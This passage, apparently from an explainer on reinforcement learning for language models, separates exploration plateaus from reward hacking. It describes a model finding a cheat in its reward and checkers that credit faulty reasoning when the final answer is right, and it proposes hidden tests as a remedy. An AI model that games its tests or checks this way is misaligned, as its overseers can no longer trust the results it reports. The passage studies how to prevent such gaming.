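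The two problems need different remedies. More exploration can help a policy stuck at low reward, but here it would only help the model find the cheat sooner. The designers would have to change the reward, for instance by adding hidden tests that the program cannot recognise. Cui and colleagues chose maths and programming tasks with automatic checkers partly to avoid reward hacking, which makes a lack of exploration a more likely cause of their plateaus. But a checker that tests only the final answer to a maths problem still rewards faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.
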